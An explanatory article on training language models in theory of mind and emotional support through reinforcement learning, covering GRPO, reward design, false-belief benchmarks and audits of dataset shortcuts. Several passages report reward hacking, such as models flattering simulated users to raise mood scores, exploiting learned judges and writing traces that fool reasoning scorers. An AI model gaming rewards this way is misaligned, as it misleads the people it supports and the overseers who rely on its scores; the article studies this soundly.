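# Training language models for theory of mind and helpful responses to others' distress

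## What the training aims at and how it works in outline

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from large amounts of text and then from further training that shapes how they answer people. Some of this further training aims to make a model better at recognising what other people believe or feel and at giving replies that help them. The model practises by answering questions about someone's beliefs or feelings, or by talking with a simulated person. Each attempt is scored, and the scores are used to adjust the model. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, though the idea is older.

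Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her employer of eleven years let her go this morning, then adds, "It's fine." To reply well, the chatbot must infer that it probably isn't fine, and that she may be frightened, ashamed or not ready to talk. It must also be consistently disposed to act for her good rather than, say, to keep her chatting. Finally, it must give a response that helps. Depending on what she can use right now, it might acknowledge what happened and ask a question, or tell her the deadline for claiming unemployment benefit.

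These come apart easily. A swindler who hears about Anna's severance pay infers her state very well, perhaps better than her friends do, and times his offer accordingly. A loyal friend with no end of goodwill takes "it's fine" at its word and congratulates her on her new freedom. Her father sees that she is frightened, badly wants to help, and sends her nine job adverts before lunch. The form letter from the benefits office may do her more good than any of them, though nobody who wrote it had her in mind. So success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, and a reward often measures only one of them directly. (For a language model, "disposition" means a pattern of behaviour: what the model tends to do across many situations, including those where nobody is scoring it.)

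Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants, intends or feels, and to predict its behaviour from that. They grade beliefs by order, meaning how deeply they are nested. "Anna thinks her savings will last until March" describes a first-order belief. "Anna thinks that Ben thinks she deserved it" describes a second-order belief, which would explain why she tells Ben it's fine but tells her sister something else.

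"Empathy" is harder to define because it can mean three things: knowing that Anna is frightened (cognitive empathy), feeling some of her fear (affective empathy), or wanting her fear to end (compassion, or empathic concern). A doctor at the end of a night shift can know that a patient is frightened and want the fear to end without sharing much of it. Papers on language models tend to use "empathy" for any of the three. They score the text of a reply, which doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

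This training has two aims. The first is to support users better. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complaint that models which are good at solving equations are often bad at consoling people. The second is safety, in the hope that a system trained to care about people will be less likely to harm them, and some proposals would include another agent's welfare in the model's own reward. Better support requires good inference and effective responses, but perhaps not much of a disposition to care. The safety aim depends on that disposition, because better inference alone would be just as useful for swindling people.

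### Learning from examples and from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler method. Someone collects example conversations, perhaps with replies by trained counsellors, and the model learns to reproduce those replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns what a good reply looks like but gets no information about how Anna would have reacted to a different one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a judge or a rule gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A raw reward is hard to interpret because 0.6 might be a poor result with someone cheerful and a very good one with someone in despair. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a reply scored than expected, and they differ in how they estimate the expected score.

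PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra copy of the model to predict the reward. If that copy predicts 0.5 for the conversation with Anna and the conversation earns 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. The extra copy takes up memory, and Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have no established best practice for training it.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them with one another. For reply $i$ with reward $r_i$ the advantage is

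$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the replies in the group. Say the model writes four replies to Anna and they earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.55, so the deviations are -0.35, -0.05, 0.05 and 0.35. Their squares average 0.0625, which makes the standard deviation 0.25, and dividing by it gives advantages of -1.4, -0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the fourth reply, pushes down every token in the first, and has little effect on the other two.

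If all four replies earn 0.6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from Anna. Lambert describes how developers often avoid this by keeping only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Very small differences in reward cause another problem. Rewards of 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56 give advantages of -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst replies changes the model as much as the earlier gap of 0.7 did. When the reward is a simulated person's mood, a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise, and the model would then be learning from it. Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, arguing that it gives more weight to questions whose answers vary little in score.

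Both algorithms limit how much an update can change a token's probability, and developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

It is unclear whether this process teaches a model anything new. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model with 7 billion parameters answered each question several times. After reinforcement learning, its most frequent answer was right more often, but the share of questions it got right at least once did not rise. The training seems to have made right answers more frequent only on questions the model could already sometimes answer. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that this may be because the training used a narrow choice of questions and a simple sampling method. If the pattern held for social reasoning, a model that never reads "it's fine" as a sign of fear would gain little from a reward for reading it correctly.

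### What a reward can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Emotion tasks can use such a reward when someone has labelled the correct answer in advance. *EmotionThinker* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions in speech, gives 1 when the predicted label matches the one in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The best reply to Anna has no such answer key, so *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes empathetic dialogue as "non-verifiable". Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores of a simulated user verifiable, but they use the word more loosely, since a language model produces those scores.

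Many recent models write a reasoning trace, in which they work the problem out, before writing a separate reply. In Anna's case, the trace might list what "it's fine" could mean. The reward need not depend on whether this reasoning is sound. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced an early open reasoning model, used two equally weighted rules to reward responses to mathematics, coding and logic problems, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. A response with a muddled trace would have earned the full reward if it happened to reach the right answer in that format.

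Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that misses what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model that tells every simulated person how strong they are may repeatedly raise their mood scores without addressing their fears. The *DeepSeek-R1* team kept learned judges out of its reasoning tasks because it had observed models hacking them in large-scale training. In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference judgements in half, trained one judge on each half, and then trained a model against only the first judge. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first judge's scores no longer appeared in the second's. A simulated person is also a learned judge, so the same thing can happen when a model is trained on its mood scores.

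Transfer is improvement on tasks, simulators or people that differ from those used in training, and it can depend heavily on the training method. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models were trained to navigate city streets by compass directions and then tested with left and right instead. Before training, per-step accuracy on that test was 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The experiment gives only limited reason to expect reinforcement learning to transfer better in conversation too, because it tested street navigation, where each step is either right or wrong.

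### The training loop

With these pieces in place, most of the training follows one cycle:

1. A scenario sets the scene. Anna, 46, lost her job this morning, says "it's fine", and hopes without admitting it that someone will ask again.
2. The model infers her state, in a reasoning trace or without writing anything down.
3. The model replies.
4. The other agent reacts. A simulated Anna answers, and may report that her mood has gone from 30 to 38 out of 100. In a conversation of several turns the cycle then goes back to the inference.
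5. A rule or a judge turns the outcome into a reward.
6. PPO, GRPO or a relative of theirs updates the model.

*CheerBots*, by Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes a loop of this kind built before ChatGPT existed. A second model played a person with something on their mind, and the reward measured how much more positive that person's emotion was in their last utterance than in their first. Only the component that chooses the emotion of the next reply learned from this reward, and it came to favour joyful, proud and caring replies. One trained version picks its replies from a stock written by humans. Human raters found it more empathetic than an untrained baseline in 50.5% of comparisons and less empathetic in 31.3%, but they were reading short written exchanges, not taking part in them. Jhan and colleagues also point out that anyone could reverse their reward to train a bot to make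 people angry, sad or anxious. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) lists a slightly earlier system, by Shin and colleagues (2020), which rewarded a predicted improvement in the user's sentiment.

Training designs differ in what the model responds to and how its responses are scored. The model can respond to a standalone question with an answer key, another player with its own goal, or a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with a set character, situation and aims. The score can come from a fixed rule, the simulated user, or a separate judge that applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics usually stay the same throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* criticizes this because the same person may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and only later advice on what to do.

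Another choice is whether to reward the state the person ends up in or the change in that state. Suppose a tactless reply lowers Anna's mood from 80 to 70, and a good one raises it from 20 to 35. If the reward is her final mood, the tactless reply scores 70 and the good one only 35. If the reward is the change, the tactless reply scores -10 and the good one 15. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change for this reason. It represents the user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions and rewards each reply by how much closer it brings that point to zero.

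A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of ten replies earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the finished answer. Conversation is harder to score this way, because a question that upsets someone on the second turn may let them talk openly on the sixth, and a reward for each turn's immediate effect would penalize that question. *MICA* therefore combines the immediate signal with a longer-range one.

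## Training on questions about what others believe and intend

In the simplest form of this training, the model reads a short story or dialogue, answers a question about what someone in it believes or intends, and earns a reward if its answer matches the answer key. Suppose Anna leaves her dismissal letter in a kitchen drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves it to a biscuit tin. If asked where Anna will look for the letter when she comes home, the model should answer that she will look in the drawer, because she didn't see Ben move it. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. It suits reinforcement learning well because a script can generate thousands of such stories and track who saw what, so every question has a known answer.

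The reward usually has one part for the layout of the response and another for the answer. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$R = S_{\text{format}} + S_{\text{correct}}$$

where $S_{\text{format}}$ is 0.1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required markers, and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the layout is right and the answer matches the key. A correct response therefore earns 1.1, a wrong answer in the right layout earns 0.1, and anything in the wrong layout earns nothing. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, use

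$$R_{\text{overall}} = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where each part is 0 or 1, so a correct response in the right layout earns 2 and a wrong one earns 1.

This difference matters little once the model has learned the layout, because every response then gets the format part of the reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Both formulas then leave a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers. If six of eight responses to a question are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about -1.73 with either formula. Like the rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*, both formulas ignore the quality of the reasoning, and at least one model has left its reasoning section nearly blank.

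### An early success, and doubts about it

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to report a positive result with this method. In an earlier version, titled *ToM-RL*, the team said that reinforcement learning "unlocks" theory of mind in small models. The new title fits what the team found when it examined how the models reached their answers.

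The team trained five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Of the 3,200 training questions, 2,000 followed the pattern of Hi-ToM, a dataset of scripted stories in which five characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave. Its questions run from order 0 (where is the object really?) to order 4 (where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is?). The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, whose makers used a search algorithm to assemble sequences of events that are hard for a chosen language model. For example, a character might secretly watch one move and miss the next.

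Lu and colleagues excluded all fourth-order questions from training. On these questions, their best model, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, improved from 17.8% to 94.5%, while GPT-4o scored 46.2%. The same model improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, an older set of short scripted stories that it had not been trained on. All five models improved on ToMi, so some of what they learned appears to have carried over.

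The smaller models, however, had largely stopped reasoning, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one response they print, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions, then gave the same answer that the largest model had reached by working through the story.

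The largest model kept writing full traces, and the evidence on those is mixed. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated their quality at 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.515 before training. DeepSeek-v3, a much larger model, scored 0.826 for its reasoning but answered only 58.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly. If reasoning produces the answers, it is odd that the trained model reasoned worse but got far more of them right. But when Lu and colleagues gave the trained model's traces to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% with the concluding sentence removed. This gain is weaker evidence for the quality of the reasoning than it appears, because a trace can give the answer away well before its conclusion. The one they print states several times where Ella thinks the tomato is.

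Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, without reasoning, did about as well as reinforcement learning. The standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM after supervised fine-tuning and 83.3% after reinforcement learning, and on ToMi it scored 80.9% and 74.0%. But supervised fine-tuning also brought scores on a school mathematics test close to zero, probably because the models had learned to answer without working anything out, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. If a model can learn to do well on Hi-ToM and ToMi from answers alone, high scores on them are poor evidence that it works out what anyone believes.

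### Seven training mixes and little transfer

Sarangi and Salam tested transfer more systematically. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. In FANToM's conversations, people join and leave, so each of them misses part of what the others say. Each dataset contributed 900 training questions. They used REINFORCE++, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but compares each reward with the average of the whole training batch.

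They kept three tests out of training. The first was the fourth-order part of Hi-ToM. The second used FANToM's conversations but asked the model to list everyone who knows a given fact, whereas the training questions had asked it to choose between two answers. The third was OpenToM, a set of longer stories, written by a language model, in which characters with likes and dislikes move each other's things. The table gives each copy's accuracy in per cent. The top row shows the untrained model prompted to reason step by step.

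| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
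| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every copy did well on what it was trained on but barely improved on anything else. On OpenToM, the seven copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, against 59.2% for the untrained model. The test has about 600 questions, so sampling error alone is around two percentage points either way, and none of these differences means much. The copy trained only on FANToM answered 91.5% of the two-way questions correctly, but it scored 40.9% when it had to list who knew what in the same kind of conversation, slightly worse than before training.

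Training on ExploreToM lowered the FANToM score from 27% to 14.5%. Even 27% is oddly low if each question offers two answers, because guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores much lower than that is probably choosing the wrong answer for a consistent reason, such as treating whatever anyone said as known to everyone. Training on ExploreToM may have strengthened that tendency rather than removed an ability.

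Training also made the model more accurate on higher-order questions than on lower-order ones. Before training, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 65.8% on first-order questions to 34.2% on fourth-order ones, as expected if deeper nesting is harder. After training on orders 1 to 3, accuracy rose with depth, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 77.5%, 86.7% and finally 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data. A copy trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8% on those and 35.0% on first-order ones. Someone who can work out what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks should also be able to work out what Ella thinks. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had found statistical patterns in the stories that give the answer away, and that these patterns are stronger in the higher-order questions.

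### Looking for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues came across the same upside-down curve in their own training on Hi-ToM, went looking for the pattern behind it, and then extended the search to eight datasets. Their audit starts with a small labelled sample from a dataset, balanced across question types and answers. They show it to a language model and ask for rules that might produce the answers cheaply, such as "choose the last container mentioned". They turn each rule $h$ into a short program with no learning in it and run it on questions outside the sample. The rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

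$$A(h) - A_0 \ge 0.2$$

where $A(h)$ is its accuracy and $A_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. The gap must also be statistically significant. A separate test measures how strongly surface features, such as the length of an answer option or the words it shares with the story, predict which option is correct. Zhong and colleagues flag a dataset that fails either test.

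They flagged four of the eight: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. In Hi-ToM, always answering with the object's location when the outermost character leaves gives 95% accuracy overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. (In "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the letter is?", Anna is the outermost character.) In FANToM, if one of two options contains the phrase "does not provide", the other is always right. In ExploreToM, two rules together reach 87% accuracy. One answers questions about a room with the only room in the story, and the other answers questions about a container with the last container mentioned.

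The two rules that Zhong and colleagues report for ToMi are less of a cheat than some of the others, because they give the right answers to questions about facts. One names the object's final location when the question asks where it "really" is, and the other names its starting location when the question asks where it was "at the beginning". They reach 75% on the dataset, so a high score on ToMi can come mostly from questions that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

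The Hi-ToM rule is more misleading because a model can use it to answer questions about beliefs without working out what anyone believes. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the kitchen, and Anna's letter is in the drawer. Anna moves it to the biscuit tin while Ben watches, and then they both leave. The model is asked where Anna thinks Ben thinks the letter is. The answer is the tin, because Ben saw the move and Anna knows he did. The shortcut gives the same answer using only the letter's location when Anna left.

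The answer changes if Ben has his back turned while Anna moves the letter and she notices that he missed it. Anna still knows that the letter is in the tin, but she now thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer. The shortcut still gives the tin, because the letter was there when she left, and is now wrong. Hi-ToM contains no stories like this, because its stated assumptions include that a character witnesses everything that happens before leaving the room. Training on it therefore cannot penalise a model for ignoring who was looking.

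Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to about 95% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. Results were similar for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace and reinforcement learning without one. Language models used as judges rated the traces' logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 after.

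### Training on the datasets that passed

Four datasets passed the audit: OpenToM; ToMATO, which asks about the beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge of characters in a conversation; and MMToM and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video. MuMA-ToM involves several people acting at once. According to Zhong and colleagues, all four ask about intentions and attitudes as well as who saw what. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and someone moves the banana away from him. The question is whether his attitude to this is positive, neutral or negative, and knowing where the banana is isn't enough to answer it.

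On OpenToM, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 83.1%, reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace to 78.7%, and reinforcement learning with a trace to 89.1%. Nearly all the advantage of reinforcement learning with a trace over supervised fine-tuning came from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and attitude questions (76% against 65%). Both methods scored 95% on first-order questions. Reinforcement learning without a trace left the attitude score at 36%, the same as before training.

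This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised model was trained only on answers and responded without reasoning. The gap between 83.1% and 89.1% therefore reflects a difference in reasoning as well as in training method. Zhong and colleagues chose this baseline because good written reasoning is expensive to collect, but it leaves open whether supervised training on examples with written reasoning would have done just as well. They do show that reinforcement learning without reasoning did worse than supervised training on answers alone. The advantage of reinforcement learning with reasoning was also smaller on ToMATO, where it reached 90.0%, compared with 87.9% for supervised training.

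They then tested whether the training carried over. All the figures below are for 7-billion-parameter models, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
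| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM, altered stories | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO | ToMATO, altered stories | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |

For the altered stories, GPT-5 changed as little of the text as possible, for example "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. This is the most direct test of shortcuts, since a model that ignores the deciding words will give its old answer. From the accuracy before and after the change, one can work out the smallest share of originally correct answers that the model must also have got right in the altered version:

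$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}} - 1}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

On OpenToM, this is 59% for the supervised model and 79% for the one trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning. When GPT-5 changed the setting of the OpenToM stories from households to hospitals, museums and airports, the reinforcement-trained model's score fell only from 89.1% to 88.2%, while the supervised model's fell from 83.1% to 76.0%.

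The transfer between datasets is the weakest part of the evidence. ExploreToM was one of the four flagged datasets, so the nine-point gain there could reflect better reasoning or better use of the patterns that two simple rules exploit. The remaining evidence comes from ToMATO, where training on OpenToM added 2.9 points, about an eighth of the 22.5 points gained by training on ToMATO itself. Supervised training did worse, lowering the model's ToMATO score by more than ten points.

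### How much the flawed data explains

Flawed data explains much of the failure that Sarangi and Salam reported. All three of their training sets were among those that Zhong and colleagues later flagged. Both teams independently found that training on ExploreToM lowered Hi-ToM accuracy, from 44.4% to 37.1% in one study and from 43.6% to about 35% in the other. Shortcuts in the data may explain this drop. A model that has learned to name the last container mentioned will usually give the object's real location, which is the wrong answer whenever a character has missed the last move. The FANToM result is also consistent with shortcut learning, because a pattern that helps a model choose between two given options doesn't help it write a list of names.

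The effect of cleaning the training data remains unclear. Training on flawed data left OpenToM scores mostly unchanged, and training on better data raised ToMATO scores only slightly, so the difference in results is small. The training recipes also differed. Zhong and colleagues used about 2,800 OpenToM questions and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) forty times that of Sarangi and Salam. A fairer comparison would train one model on flawed stories and another on audited ones, with the same recipe and number of questions, and test both on an audited dataset that neither had seen.

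Passing the audit doesn't prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. The search finds only rules that a language model can propose and that beat the baseline by 20 points, and Zhong and colleagues say that there may be others. The supervised model lost 17 points when a few words in the stories changed, which gives some reason to suspect that OpenToM has shortcuts the search missed, though some of the loss came from edits that left the right answer ambiguous. None of the audited text goes beyond second-order beliefs, because every higher-order dataset that the team could find had heavy shortcuts.

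### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Because a right answer can come from bad reasoning, training can score the reasoning too. Zhong and colleagues tried a modest version of this. About half of their trained model's genuine mistakes came from confusing whose mind or which object the question was about, such as answering what Ben thinks when asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. They therefore had the model label, at each level of nesting, whose belief it was considering and what that belief was about, and added a reward of 1 if every label was correct. A fixed rule can check these labels, so the added reward doesn't depend on a judge that the model could learn to fool. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO.

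Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) began *Social-R1* by writing harder questions. Their dataset, ToMBench-Hard, has 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks such as white lies and irony. Trained annotators checked the questions, many of which depend on a detail that one character couldn't have known. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025, scored 87% and 88% on the questions from *ToM-RL* but only about 60% on ToMBench-Hard, where human experts scored 89%.

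They used 700 of the questions to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by GRPO. The reward is

$$R = F \cdot L \cdot \left[ wK + \tau v (S + C) \right]$$

$K$ is the usual reward for matching the answer key, and $w$ is its weight. For $S$, GPT-4o judges whether the trace follows four steps in order: noticing the social cues, interpreting them, identifying what people want, and choosing a response. $C$ comes from a separate model that scores whether those steps are true to the story. The constant $\tau$ scales both $S$ and $C$, and their shared weight $v$ grows during training, so the model first learns to answer correctly and training then puts increasing emphasis on reasoning well. $F$ depends on layout, and $L$ shrinks the whole reward when a trace is repetitive, very short or very long. $F$ and $L$ multiply everything else, so even a correct answer gets little reward if its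 trace rambles.

The 8-billion-parameter model's average score over eight tests rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 70.7%. A version that Wu and colleagues trained with only the answer and layout rewards reached 70.0%, so most of this model's improvement came from rewarding right answers to hard questions, and scoring the reasoning added 2.7 points. Scoring the reasoning mattered more for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 58.2% to 63.3% without it and to 68.8% with it.

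The larger model improved by an average of about 14 points on the six tests, out of eight, whose questions came from datasets not used in training. That is much more transfer than Sarangi and Salam found, and from fewer training questions, but the gains were very uneven. Accuracy rose by 11 points on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, by 4 on TactfulToM, which tests whether a model understands white lies, and by almost nothing on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The 19-point gain on MotiveBench, which has questions about people's motives, looks inflated because the untrained model did unusually badly there, scoring 68.8% with its reasoning switched on and 79.3% with it off. The model also gained 16 points on Hi-ToM, but that is one of the flagged datasets.

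Still, the contrast suggests that variety matters. When a script generates questions by shuffling containers and exits, a single rule can often answer most of them. No such rule works for questions written by people about sarcasm, mixed feelings and failed plans. The base models may also explain part of the difference, since Qwen3 had already learned to write long reasoning traces before this training and Qwen2.5 had not.

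Wu and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind 80 answers, step by step. Models rewarded only for their answers often scored higher on final answers than on interpreting the characters, so they reached some correct answers through mistaken accounts of what people felt or knew. With the full reward, interpretations were correct in 77.5% of cases, compared with 71.3% when the team removed the content score. The evidence on what each part of the reward contributes is shaky, however, because the detailed scores for ToMBench, one of the eight tests, appear to contain a copying error. The 8-billion-parameter model without the structure reward has exactly the same figures in all six categories as the 4-billion-parameter model.

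Scoring the reasoning makes the reward depend on two learned judges, and a model can learn to write traces that score well without reasoning better. The content judge agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs of traces, and a model could exploit the kinds of cases where they disagree. The content judge also learned from explanations that o3 wrote after seeing the official answer, so where the answer key is wrong, it rewards well-argued explanations of the wrong answer.

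The example that Wu and colleagues use to showcase their model may be such a case. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, her mother prefers museums, and the model must choose where Isabella most likely invites Ethan on a trip. The correct answer, according to the key, is a museum tour. Nothing in the story connects Ethan with museums, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest, as most people probably would. The trained model chose the museum tour, arguing that Isabella was looking for a compromise, even though only her mother would enjoy it.

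A related system, *ZenGen* (2026), uses both kinds of reward. It checks answers against a key for questions that have one and scores the reasoning on other tasks. Of the questions with a key, it keeps only those the model gets right some of the time.

### From a right answer to good treatment

Even when a model reasons soundly to a correct answer, it may not use that answer in anything else it does. SimpleToM, another of the eight tests, has separate questions about what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether the action was reasonable. The untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 94.4% of the questions about knowledge, but only 57.1% of those about actions and 33.7% of those about reasonableness. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same gap by training models to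 connect what a person has seen with what that person will do.

Wu and colleagues' training largely closed the gap on SimpleToM, raising the score for actions to 92.0% and for judgements to 99.5%. But in all of these experiments the model only answers questions about people in a story. It cannot affect them, and none of the rewards depends on how they fare. A model that correctly infers that Ben still expects to find Anna's letter in the drawer could help Anna keep it private or tell Ben it is in the biscuit tin.

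## Getting a model to use what it has inferred

A language model can correctly infer what someone wants and then write a reply that ignores it. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot to help him answer his friend Anna, who has written, "I keep going over that meeting. I don't know what I did wrong." The chatbot tells Ben that Anna probably wants to be heard, but then drafts a message with six tips for finding a new job.

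Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5 got 98.5% of the awareness questions right, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the reasonableness questions. GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3%. Each question has two possible answers, so 15.3% is far below chance, probably because the model judges Mary by what the reader knows.

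Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before asking about behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. So the models could use the inference when it was in the prompt, but often failed to use it without the reminder. The reminder helped less consistently with judgements of reasonableness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, while Llama 3.1 405B's reached only 25.8%.

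Asking the models to think step by step improved their predictions of behaviour less than the reminder did. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering how the neighbour could know about the snake.

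A similar gap appears in models' replies to people. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on questions about emotions and social situations, and separately ranked their conversational replies by comparing them in pairs. In English, GPT-5 came second on the questions and eighth on the replies, while Kimi K2 came sixth on the questions and first on the replies. In one of the Chinese conversations, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a menu of options. Doubao, which had done worse on the questions, named the hurt she had only hinted at.

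This comparison is weaker evidence than SimpleToM because it doesn't check whether a model that answered a person badly had understood that person. GPT-5 got only 53.8% of the English questions right, so some of its poor replies may reflect poor inferences. Offering solutions isn't always wrong, either. GPT-5's English replies ranked last for naturalness but second for regulating the user's emotions.

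### Imitating good replies

The simplest remedy is to train on conversations in which people already respond well. *Before and After ChatGPT* lists an early example from 2021, a system trained on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. Before each reply, the system wrote a token that named a support strategy, such as reflecting the person's feelings. Choosing the kind of reply before the words might have kept Ben's draft from turning into a list of tips. But the automatic scores measured how closely the wording matched the human supporter's reply, so a kind message in different words would score badly.

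Imitation also doesn't show a model how people react to other replies. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* by recording reactions along with replies. They placed 100 language-model agents on a 10-by-10 grid and gave them controversial questions. An agent drafted an answer, nearby agents rated and criticised it, and the first agent revised it. These simulations produced 169,000 training examples.

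A model with 7 billion parameters then learned to favour well-rated answers, to write the criticism, and to turn a bad answer into a better one. For the first and last of these tasks, the training minimised

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_i \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\}$$

where $J_i$ is the ordinary imitation loss for answer $i$ (low when the model finds that answer probable), $r_i$ is its rating, and $\lambda$ and $M$ are constants. The first term on its own would be plain imitation of the best answer. The sum adds a penalty whenever a worse answer isn't sufficiently less probable than the best one, and it demands a wider gap where the ratings differ more.

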